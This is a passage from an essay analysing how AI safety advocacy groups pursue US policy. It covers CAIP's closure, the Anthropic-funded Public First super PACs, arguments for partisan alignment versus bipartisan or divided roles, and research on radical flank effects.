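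In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political aptitude. It said CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought but still below its "especially high bar" for funding 501(c)(4) groups. It also said there were now several good advocacy organisations and too few donors to fund them all. A manager at another fund thought CAIP did not clearly distinguish the risk of human extinction from ordinary problems such as unreliable software. In response, Green-Lowe cited articles in which CAIP had discussed extinction plainly. The former research fellow blamed both CAIP and its funders. He or she said CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and disagreed internally about its direction, while funders had set the bar for advocacy too high.

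These explanations could all be true, since a funder that expects more from lobbying groups than from research groups will be quicker to reject a lobbying group with management problems. CAIP's closure shows that an open advocate can have regular access to Congress and still fail because a few donors change their minds, so it is poor evidence about whether open advocacy works. It also doesn't show that donors had rejected advocacy in general, because Open Philanthropy gave large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies too. CAIP's failure to get a law passed is weak evidence about open advocacy as well, because the group was mainly trying to have a bill and a set of relationships ready for a crisis, and it closed before one came.

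### Honesty about aims

If a group says it wants a licensing law, a legislator can treat its evidence with caution and ask opponents for a reply. If the law passes, people can judge the group by the results. A group that hides the same goal behind a "neutral" briefing takes away those chances. If its aim comes out later, the legislator has reason to doubt even the accurate parts of the briefing, and may start to distrust advisers who really were neutral.

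Green-Lowe makes a similar argument against AI safety groups that present themselves as general national security think tanks. If politicians believe them, they have little reason to call them in an AI emergency, since Washington is full of policy experts with better connections. If politicians see through the disguise, they learn that the group misrepresents itself and does so badly. This slightly overstates the case, because a group that privately worries about catastrophe may also know a lot about chip exports, and officials might call it about those. But if Hall and Deardorff are right that legislators can usually work out a group's goals from its record, hiding those goals achieves little.

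He also thinks that if experts expected a disaster and said nothing until the politics seemed favourable, the public could reasonably ask why nobody had warned them.

CAIP was more direct in some settings than in others. It held panels on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet staff who didn't know the organisation. This wasn't stealth advocacy, since the speakers had a range of views and CAIP was open about its mission, but someone who came to hear about music might not have expected to become a lobbying contact.

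Being honest about a goal also doesn't guarantee balanced evidence. An advocate can say it wants a law and still leave out the best study against it. People who know its goal know to check its evidence, but that helps less when they have only 20 minutes for the whole proposal.

### A super PAC for each party

Public First is a much better-funded attempt at cross-party advocacy. Its founders, Carson and Stewart, wanted to promote AI safeguards and counter $100 million in political spending by the technology industry, according to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies. Each leads the super PAC for his own party, which probably makes its help easier for candidates to accept. A Republican in a primary would rather have help from a committee that supports only Republicans than from one that also supports Democrats.

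Public First Action wants candidates of both parties to say where they stand on AI, and wants the subject to become a normal part of campaigns, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of passing laws while few people are watching. Carson reasons that politicians need to know someone will defend them. Axios quoted his promise that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

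The network's best-known donor is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. When it gave Public First Action $20 million in February, Anthropic (2026) listed four priorities that the group would pursue with politicians of any party:

- transparency about how frontier developers manage risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
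- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

The second priority leaves room for a deal, because Public First Action could accept preemption in return for a strong enough federal law.

Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July and said that the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement hadn't mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as help for a group backing congressional candidates. The restriction may not change much in practice, because if Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

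By July, Anthropic was also asking for more than transparency. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block dangerous models had been central to CAIP's bill two years earlier. CAIP may not have influenced the change, but a leading AI company was now publicly asking for a power that few others in the debate had supported when CAIP proposed it.

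### Other groups that lobby both parties

ARI wants Washington offices to call it first with any question about AI. It works on present-day harms as well as catastrophic risks, and employs people with traditional policy experience alongside researchers. This gives offices more reasons to call ARI than they had to call CAIP, which left moderate bills to groups like ARI to concentrate on mandatory safety rules.

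Encode relies more on grassroots support and works in the states as well as in Congress. It officially co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. It has received grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work. The Secure AI Project concentrates on state legislatures and worked with Bores on the RAISE Act.

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, is more direct. Its long-term plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for halting the development of superintelligence to avoid human extinction. Its staff explain the danger to legislators and ask them to support binding rules publicly. Outsiders can count public endorsements, unlike private edits to a bill, but an endorsement commits a legislator to much less than a vote does. PauseAI US, which wants a global treaty against building such systems, has held more than 100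 meetings with federal and state policymakers. The blank stares CAIP got therefore don't prove that policymakers always turn away groups that ask for a ban, though getting a meeting is a low bar.

### Richer opponents and interested donors

In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, by Green-Lowe's count. When CAIP made its final appeal for money, it had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress. Most of the companies' lobbyists would have jobs even without AI safety bills, because the companies also lobby on issues like copyright, electricity and privacy. Green-Lowe sees this as a reason to start early. The companies will notice any serious bill whenever it appears, so waiting would not reduce their time to organise, but it would leave advocates less time to practise and find allies. He points out that SB 1047 attracted support from Hollywood actors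 who worried that AI would replace them.

Elections are less one-sided. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, and Axios reported that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June after giving its affiliates $20 million. But advocates of regulation had also raised large sums. CNBC (2026) found that the two biggest AI networks had together raised more than $200 million and already spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates. After the November elections, Public First claimed "a crushing blow" against the industry's efforts (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

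This money makes it easier for opponents to call the advocates a front. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, describes Anthropic as the Public First network's main funder and says critics have suggested that the policies would benefit Anthropic's business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the "Big AI" donors who gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. On this view, Public First is one part of the industry campaigning against another.

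Anthropic replies that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to burden small competitors, but it is less convincing on other policies. Anthropic also wants tighter chip export controls and action against distillation attacks, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Both policies could hold back its Chinese rivals. A policy can benefit both the public and the company that promotes it, but legislators have reason to ask for evidence from someone else. Public First would improve its reputation more by openly opposing Anthropic on an important bill than by declaring its independence.

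Undisclosed donors are a bigger problem for the honesty argument. Anthropic was Public First Action's only disclosed donor in April, according to Axios, but its $20 million was about a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. People can't judge the motives of donors they don't know about, as they can with Anthropic. Transformer pointed out that two groups on the other side of the debate, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, also obscured their funding, but that only Public First Action was passing such money to super PACs.

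### Earning trust from both parties

Supporting politicians in both parties can annoy both. A Democrat may see Defending Our Values as a committee that helps elect Republicans, and a Republican may notice how much of the network's money has gone to Jobs and Democracy. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That should help with the Republican's complaint, but it might make the Democrat's worse.

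CAIP hired people from both parties and tried to write material that neither side would find hostile. Public First instead uses a different spokesman to address each party, so Stewart can tell conservatives that AI rules protect children and American workers while Carson speaks to Democrats. Separate messages are probably more persuasive to each audience, though opponents will look for conflicts between them.

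A cross-party advocate needs legislators in both parties to believe that it will support them if they vote for AI rules and oppose them if they don't. It doesn't need them to see it as neutral. Its promise of support or opposition is fairly easy to keep in a primary, where the seat usually stays with the same party. The promise is much harder to keep in a close general election that could decide control of the House, because rewarding one helpful Republican or Democrat might give control of every committee to a party that is less willing to regulate AI.

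## The case for joining one political side

A group that works mainly for one party never has to choose between rewarding a helpful Republican and keeping Democrats in charge of the House. People who favour partisan alignment also think it gets more done, because the largest policy changes often begin in one party's platform, a party acts on what its own coalition demands, and an issue belonging to neither party is easy to trade away. Some add that treating the parties alike is inaccurate when they behave very differently.

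### Leicht's three sources of leverage

Joining a political side is meant to solve a problem that Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, described in his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. According to Leicht, the first safety advocates did well because politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and wanted experts to explain it. Rishi Sunak met several of these advocates as UK prime minister, then founded the country's AI Safety Institute and hosted the first safety summit. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Advocates could no longer rely on being the first to inform politicians and needed some way to make them care.

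Leicht considered three ways to get AI policy passed. One is public pressure, which safety groups lacked because voters who support AI rules in polls rarely name AI among the issues they care about most. Another is a place in a party's platform. Majorities change, so the party will eventually have a chance to pass the policy, and most laws are harder to repeal than to pass. The last is the low-visibility deal that Slow Boring recommends, which works only if the policy imposes so little burden that neither party gains by publicizing it.

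He thought AI safety had none of these. It was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not enough for Democrats to make it law if they won. Republicans associated it with Biden's regulation of technology. Democrats barely objected when Vance disowned AI safety in Paris, and no prominent Democrat had campaigned on regulating AI.

The part about Democratic indifference is now out of date. A month before the 2026 elections, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a rush of competing Democratic proposals. Public pressure has grown too, though it's hard to say how much. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll, however, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor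 Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people said the same about corruption and the cost of living. Many voters apparently care about AI, but few would switch parties over it alone. A party can therefore neglect the issue fairly safely, unless people inside the party press it to act.

Leicht wanted safety groups to stop collecting left-wing associations and to consider giving up proposals that Republicans dislike. People who favour joining a side draw the opposite lesson from the same diagnosis. They argue that if Republicans are already punishing AI safety for its link with Democrats, safety groups may as well join the Democrats and get something in return.

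### From a party's platform to a law

The usual model for joining one side is health insurance. The leading Democratic candidates for president in 2008 all published plans to expand coverage, so the party took office already committed to a bill. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a Republican vote. In 2022 Democrats again passed a major law alone, the Inflation Reduction Act, whose energy and climate spending was initially estimated at about $370 billion. The quiet bipartisan deal on clean-energy research in 2020 was worth about a tenth of that.

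Curry and Lee found that victories like these are rare. But a group that wants the government to license frontier models might reasonably prefer a small chance of one sweeping law to a good chance of several modest ones.

A group has to matter to the party to get its policies into the platform. Kathleen Bawn and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012) that an American party is an alliance of interest groups and activists who each want something from government. These groups and activists choose candidates who will deliver it, and they do much of this in nomination contests because ordinary voters pay little attention to policy details. On this theory, an AI group gains influence by supplying money, volunteers or votes that it could later withdraw, while a neutral adviser could withdraw only its advice.

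Suppose party leaders are finishing a spending bill that includes mandatory audits of frontier models, which 40 members of each party like. The Democrats won't give up health subsidies and the Republicans won't give up border funding, because powerful groups in their coalitions would never forgive them. Dropping the audits would do little political harm to either party. Leaders can care more about avoiding the anger of one important ally than about keeping a provision that 80 members like.

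Democratic strategists thought AI was still in this position in September 2026. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) cites a poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of AI, social media and large technology companies. The five strategists and pollsters Winsor interviewed wanted Democrats to claim the issue, and blamed industry money and timid leaders for the delay. They all work in Democratic politics, so they had an obvious reason to see an opportunity for their party. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that month that Bores also wanted his party to agree on a common position.

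When no party owns a cause, its supporters have a much harder time adding a provision to a bill than removing one. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws even though no party owned the opposition to it, but few senators would fight for the moratorium once it became awkward. Its defeat therefore doesn't show that people can get a provision into a bill without a party behind them.

### Mann and Ornstein on uneven parties

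By 2012, Thomas Mann of the Brookings Institution and Norman Ornstein of the conservative American Enterprise Institute had studied Congress for about 40 years, and reporters regularly quoted them as impartial experts. That year they published *It's Even Worse Than It Looks* and a Washington Post essay based on it. They argued that the Republican Party had become an "insurgent outlier" that was ideologically extreme, hostile to compromise, unmoved by evidence, and unwilling to treat its opponents as legitimate.

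One of Mann and Ornstein's examples was a 2010 bill to create a commission on the national debt. Seven Republican senators who had cosponsored the bill voted against it after President Obama endorsed it, and it fell short of 60 votes. Mann and Ornstein agreed that Democrats had an extreme wing and sometimes used rough tactics, but they thought the difference between the parties was too large to ignore. They wrote that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality".

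One argument for taking a side is that neutral language can hide who is responsible. If seven senators sink their own bill and the news reports that "Congress" failed to agree, voters can't tell whom to blame, and the senators have no reason to behave differently next time. Similarly, if one party has blocked three versions of an AI audit bill, an adviser who writes that "both parties have concerns" would mislead a donor or a new staff member about which party is blocking it.

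Mann and Ornstein said they lost some of their standing by speaking candidly. By their account, the Sunday political talk shows did not invite them to discuss the book, though producers may have had reasons unrelated to their candour. Mann told The Huffington Post later that year that he could no longer serve as a neutral source in major newspapers, because reporters now thought they had to balance him with a Republican. The book became a bestseller, and Ornstein stayed at AEI. They seem to have lost their role as neutral experts but gained a larger audience for their argument.

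Conservatives had serious counterarguments. Peter Wehner, who served in three Republican administrations, argued in The New York Times in 2015 that Democrats had moved further left since the 1990s than Republicans had moved right. He compared Obama with Bill Clinton, who had signed strict limits on welfare and announced the end of big government. Mann and Ornstein had relied partly on scores calculated from congressional votes. Those scores depend on which bills reach a vote, so they are a poor guide to whether a party's position on a particular issue has changed over 20 years.

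Another answer is that a minority party is supposed to oppose the majority. Voters who elected Republicans in 2010 often wanted them to stop Obama's agenda, and calling the result dysfunction assumes that the agenda should have passed. Senate Republicans also complained that the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, kept blocking their amendments, which left obstruction as their main source of influence. Many conservatives also distrust the academics and journalists who judge the parties, because those professions lean left. An AI group that tells Republicans that experts consider their party the problem should expect these objections.

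Wehner's reply is about policy positions, while Mann and Ornstein's best examples are about conduct, so both could be right. Even if Mann and Ornstein are entirely right, an analyst can say one party is worse without working for the other. Their argument is a good reason to give up false balance but a weaker reason to join a party, and it is weaker still in AI policy if the parties differ less there than in general.

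### Making AI money politically toxic

The left-populist case for taking sides begins with corporate power. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) makes this case to readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Its author managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the Guardrails Alliance. The essay describes the fight for AI safety as "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". It argues that any rule that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also greatly reduce the companies' profits. The author therefore expects no help from OpenAI or Anthropic when such a rule is discussed, and dismisses the idea that Anthropic is the good company of the two.

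This argument directly challenges Public First, which depends heavily on Anthropic's money. The premise about profits is stronger than the conclusion, because a company may accept a costly rule if it also binds competitors, and Anthropic has publicly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But the argument is right that a safety group shouldn't make its plans depend on a company's continued support for rules that would hurt that company.

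Gage quotes the Guardrails Alliance as saying, "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic." A candidate who accepts industry money gets advertisements, but may lose votes when opponents publicise where the money came from. If this loses more votes than the advertisements win, candidates will start refusing the money and donors will have less reason to offer it. A small group could in principle defeat a much richer one this way. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Alliance planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. This was less than 1% of what the industry network had raised.

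One of the three was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist. Opposing Gomez made the threat believable to Democrats in safe seats, who have little to fear from Republicans. Donors have also felt pressure. Curi reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers objected.

Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group whose support many progressives now reject. He thinks the effort is having an impact, according to *'Stand With the People'* (Common Dreams, 2026). *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. Bawn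 and colleagues would expect a group that wanted a place in the coalition to behave this way.

Tomorrow Together is more plainly a Democratic group. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, founded it with Karthik Ganapathy in September 2026. It spent $4 million campaigning against four vulnerable House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group then bought $2.5 million of advertisements against the Republican senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. All six Republicans lost, in a very good year for Democrats.

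Ten days after the election, the group announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Flaherty told the Associated Press that AI had been "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The timing fits the health insurance model, since a party that wants to legislate in 2029 needs its candidates to make promises in 2027 and 2028.

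A party group and a safety group can want different things from the same campaign. If Republicans backed strict rules for frontier AI, a safety group would have achieved its goal, but a party group like Tomorrow Together would have lost an issue that sets its party apart from Republicans, and might have to explain why the Republican rules weren't good enough.

### Safeguards from inside the Republican coalition

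Conservatives who want AI rules have their own reason to be open partisans. Leicht describes politicians hearing a clever proposal and reflexively wondering whether the other side wanted it last year. A Republican with a long record on abortion or immigration is much less likely to raise that suspicion.

Partisanship can also make a warning more informative. Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a decision-maker can rationally prefer an adviser who shares their leanings. A neutral expert might recommend AI regulation for many reasons, but if an adviser who usually opposes regulation recommends it, a Republican official learns that the case was strong enough to overcome the adviser's bias.

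The fight over the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws shows how conservatives can influence Republican legislators. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist and *War Room* host, campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed to a shorter version with exceptions for children's safety and for artists. After a day of criticism, some of it from conservatives, she abandoned the deal and led the amendment that removed the moratorium from the bill. Conservative critics could threaten her with the loss of her own supporters, which a Democratic group could not have done.

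Some conservatives want to do much more than preserve state laws. In September 2025 the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Winsor reports that Democratic strategists fear Hawley could outflank them on AI in 2028. ABC News reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has also distanced himself from Trump's position.

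The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, came to AI safety through its concern for children and communities. In September 2026 it joined progressive groups such as Public Citizen in signing a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also called the risk to humanity "plausibly existential". A Republican senator can see from the Institute's signature, but not from Public Citizen's, that supporting the letter needn't mean joining the left.

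A reader's comment on Transformer describes how the argument might sound on the populist right: people would permanently lose their jobs and live on government payments, with no way to improve their position through hard work. The commenter thinks this would horrify Trump's supporters if they heard it in their own terms, and that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration.

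The messenger has to be genuine, or at least survive scrutiny. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First of being a front for effective altruists who wanted conservative cover. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the group's founding document. The article is hostile, and its claims about motives are allegations, but any conservative AI group with safety donors should expect the same attack. Public First Action's $15 million conservative project is open to it too.

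Conservative advocates also have a harder job than their Democratic counterparts, because their party's president opposes regulating AI. They can sometimes stop a bill, as they did in 2025, but to pass one they have to change Trump's mind or wait until he leaves office. Bannon and Bernie Sanders both appeared at a conference on AI risks in September, but Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, thought it unclear how their shared desire for action would lead to anything concrete.

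### Sixty votes, a veto and the next election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Trump remains president for two more years. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands. Democrats had 47 seats before the election, so seven gains would give them 54 if they lost none. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

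Congress can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which Democrats used for the Inflation Reduction Act. But reconciliation is meant for taxes, spending and debt, and senators can strike out provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental. The moratorium's drafters tried to satisfy this rule by tying it to federal broadband money. A tax on computing power might qualify, but a requirement to audit frontier models before release probably wouldn't. To pass such a requirement, a party would need an unusually large majority, an end to the filibuster, or votes from the other party.

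Supporters of joining one side can answer that a majority has other uses. Franzen lists investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees, and Casar promised before the election that Democrats would call AI chief executives to testify. State legislatures are more promising. Most don't need a supermajority to pass ordinary bills, and one party firmly controls several large states, including California and New York. But the federal government could still preempt the laws they pass.

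Either party may try to undo what the other passes alone. Executive orders are the easiest to undo, as happened with Biden's order on AI. Laws last longer on average, but not always. The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017 when a repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, whereas Republicans cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits in 2025. Millions of people would have noticed losing their health insurance, but few voters would know they had anything to defend in an AI safety rule, because its benefit is largely an accident that never happens. Every regulated company, however, would know exactly what it was paying. Leicht claims that party victories are hard to reverse except on extraordinarily politicised issues, and a campaign to make AI money toxic could help turn AI into one.

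### What the rest of the coalition wants

A group that joins a coalition also takes on its allies' priorities. The former Mamdani campaign manager welcomes this, and argues that rules on health benefits, job losses and chatbots in schools also reduce AI companies' profits and protect society from other harms. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues from the progressive side that people who truly believe AI could destroy humanity should be willing to sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent it.

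That's a fair demand if the sacrifice leads to safety rules, but many potential allies don't believe in the danger. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) tries to persuade socialists who see warnings about AI as exaggerations that benefit the industry. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* observes that, in the wider opposition, parents, unions and campaigners against data centres disagree about both the threat and the remedy. Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* predicts that a mass movement would end up promoting unworkable proposals for this reason.

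In *the flood*, Leicht later described an example he considered worse than bad messaging. A draft bill associated with the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan offered real safety gains in exchange for preempting many state laws. ARI ran advertisements against her that attacked preemption and linked it to murders and school shootings, but did not mention the safety rules. ARI may have been right that a better deal was available. It also lobbies both parties, so a group can face pressure to oppose such a bill without joining either one. But alignment makes that pressure harder to resist. If the next draft contains strong testing requirements and also overrides state laws on chatbots and children, a safety group inside the Democratic coalition may have to either oppose the rules it was founded to win or break with its allies on the issue they care about most.

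## The case for dividing the roles among separate groups

People who want to divide the roles accept that each organisation has to choose between advising, campaigning and joining a side, but they deny that the whole field has to make the same choice. One group can brief officials of both parties while another campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and a third explains AI risk to conservatives in conservative terms. A safety group inside the Democratic coalition can't easily support a bill that its allies hate, but it can leave that to a group outside the coalition.

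AI policy groups already divide the roles to some extent. METR investigates accidents, CAIP left moderate bills to ARI, and Public First has a super PAC for each party. But this division only helps if officials and voters judge each group by its own conduct.

### Why Leicht wants many unconnected groups

Leicht makes the fullest case in *The Flood*, his July 2026 essay about a coming surge of donations. Leading AI companies were preparing to go public, which would make many of their employees rich, and many of those employees care about AI safety. Only a handful of advocacy groups were ready to take their money. He thought the most visible ones had all bet on blocking federal preemption, in alliance with unions, child-safety groups and populists, and waiting for a better deal. He had liked Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, and admits to some bias.

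He expects concentrated money to attract opposing money. If there is one big fund for AI safety and one against it, each has to show politicians that its endorsement matters, so whenever one backs a candidate, the other has a reason to attack that candidate. Both then spend heavily in the same district, as they did in Bores's primary, and other politicians learn to avoid the subject.

A single fund is also cheaper to attack than several separate ones. If one fund supports 20 candidates, its opponents can look into its donors once and reuse the same advertisement in 20 districts. If five unrelated funds support four candidates each, and one belongs to defence hawks and another to trade unions, the opponents may need five different advertisements. Leicht doubts that anyone could pass off the government's most hawkish AI security officials as effective altruists.

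Separate groups can also reach more politicians. A Republican with unorthodox views might listen to a safety donor, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid any group with ties to an AI company, and a moderate who likes the technology industry would avoid the usual supporters of regulation. A bill that needs 60 Senate votes may need support from all three kinds of politician.

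The opposite plan is to put everything into one fund and one strategy. Its supporters think that Democrats will write the rules for AI and that no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should fund the coalition that includes those groups. A large fund can also send a clearer signal. If it plans to spend $10 million defending senators who vote for mandatory audits, senators know which vote will earn its support. If ten funds each plan to spend $1 million supporting a different bill, a senator can back the least demanding bill and claim to support AI safety.

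Leicht replies that political money has sharply falling returns. The first donations pay for finding a message that suits a politician and give them a reason to care. Later ones mostly go towards winning elections, which is much harder. He cites Bores's defeat, but one loss to a front-runner is thin evidence. His better argument is that nobody yet knows which AI safety policy is best, so a united movement might win a law that doesn't work. He would rather see safety groups fight each other in Congress than unite behind ideas they aren't sure about. Green-Lowe, who thinks almost any mandatory second opinion would improve on the status quo, has less reason to want competing proposals.

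Dividing the field also leaves each group with fewer staff. By Green-Lowe's 2025 count, eight groups of equal size would have had about seven full-time advocates each. Leicht agrees that talent is a serious bottleneck but thinks funders can ease it if they start recruiting experienced political staff early.

### Whether outsiders tell the groups apart

Opponents have an interest in treating the groups as one. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) puts METR and RAND in the same "blob" as researchers who used to work against online disinformation, and accuses these experts of being partisan while posing as neutral. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) links organisations that warn about AI to backers friendly to Anthropic. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*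 (2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

These attacks don't prove that officials fail to see the differences. Leicht offered more direct evidence in 2025, when he wrote that senior administration officials, whom he didn't name, were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. If he is right, officials may not treat a group as separate even if it has its own name, staff and message.

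In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both a critic and a defender of the AI safety community responded by discussing it as a single group, without separating protesters from everyone else. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it wasn't appropriate to blame the AI safety community.

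AI companies seem to make finer distinctions. That summer OpenAI let METR's investigators read its agents' unedited reasoning, which it probably wouldn't have done if it saw METR as part of PauseAI. Most voters may not have an opinion either way. According to Transformer, the public can hardly tell AI safety from effective altruism, but it also quotes Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for AI safety content creators, on the usual reaction outside Washington and Silicon Valley: "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of the groups can't confuse them, though fewer people will be in that position as the groups buy more advertising.

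### Experiments on radical flanks

If people notice both a moderate group and a more extreme one, the extreme group might make the moderate one look reasonable, or it might make the whole movement look dangerous. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested for it in two experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022).

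In the first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online read about two animal rights groups. The first group had either a moderate aim or an extreme one (ending all human use of animals), and used either peaceful tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone. Support for it averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about extreme tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both gaps are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

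The first group's aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. This makes the result hard to apply to AI groups, which differ more in their aims than in their tactics. PauseAI US and ARI ask for very different things, but neither damages property. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that one group's demand for a ban makes another group's request for audits look moderate.

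Later studies have had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, showed fake newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in a British experiment and 455 in an American one. The radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but mainly lost support themselves in the American one. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, found a positive link between real radical protests and support for moderates. But Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, think surveys around real events support the effect only "to a very small extent".

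In the largest of these studies, readers' reactions differed with the political leaning of the news outlet. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify opinions in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised demonstrations, with Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. Neither pattern held over longer periods. The study is observational, and people who post comments aren't typical readers. But if American readers react the same way, a radical AI group could help moderates with Democrats while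 hurting them with Republicans, whose votes they also need.

Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are closely aligned. British Conservatives tried this in 2023, when the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", a group known for disrupting traffic and sporting events. Newspapers also linked the two through Dale Vince, a businessman who had donated to both. Labour still won the next election and, as Berglund and colleagues note, kept its policy of banning new North Sea oil and gas licences.

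### Heritage and Heritage Action

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank founded in 1973, shows what can happen when a research group and an advocacy group share a name. Its founders wanted research to reach Congress before a vote. For decades, Heritage refused to create a political arm because, as one of its scholars told The New Republic, "it would undermine the status of our research" (*A 31-Year-Old Is Tearing Apart the Heritage Foundation*, 2013). Heritage dropped its objection after a liberal rival, the Center for American Progress, outfought it over President Obama's health plan.

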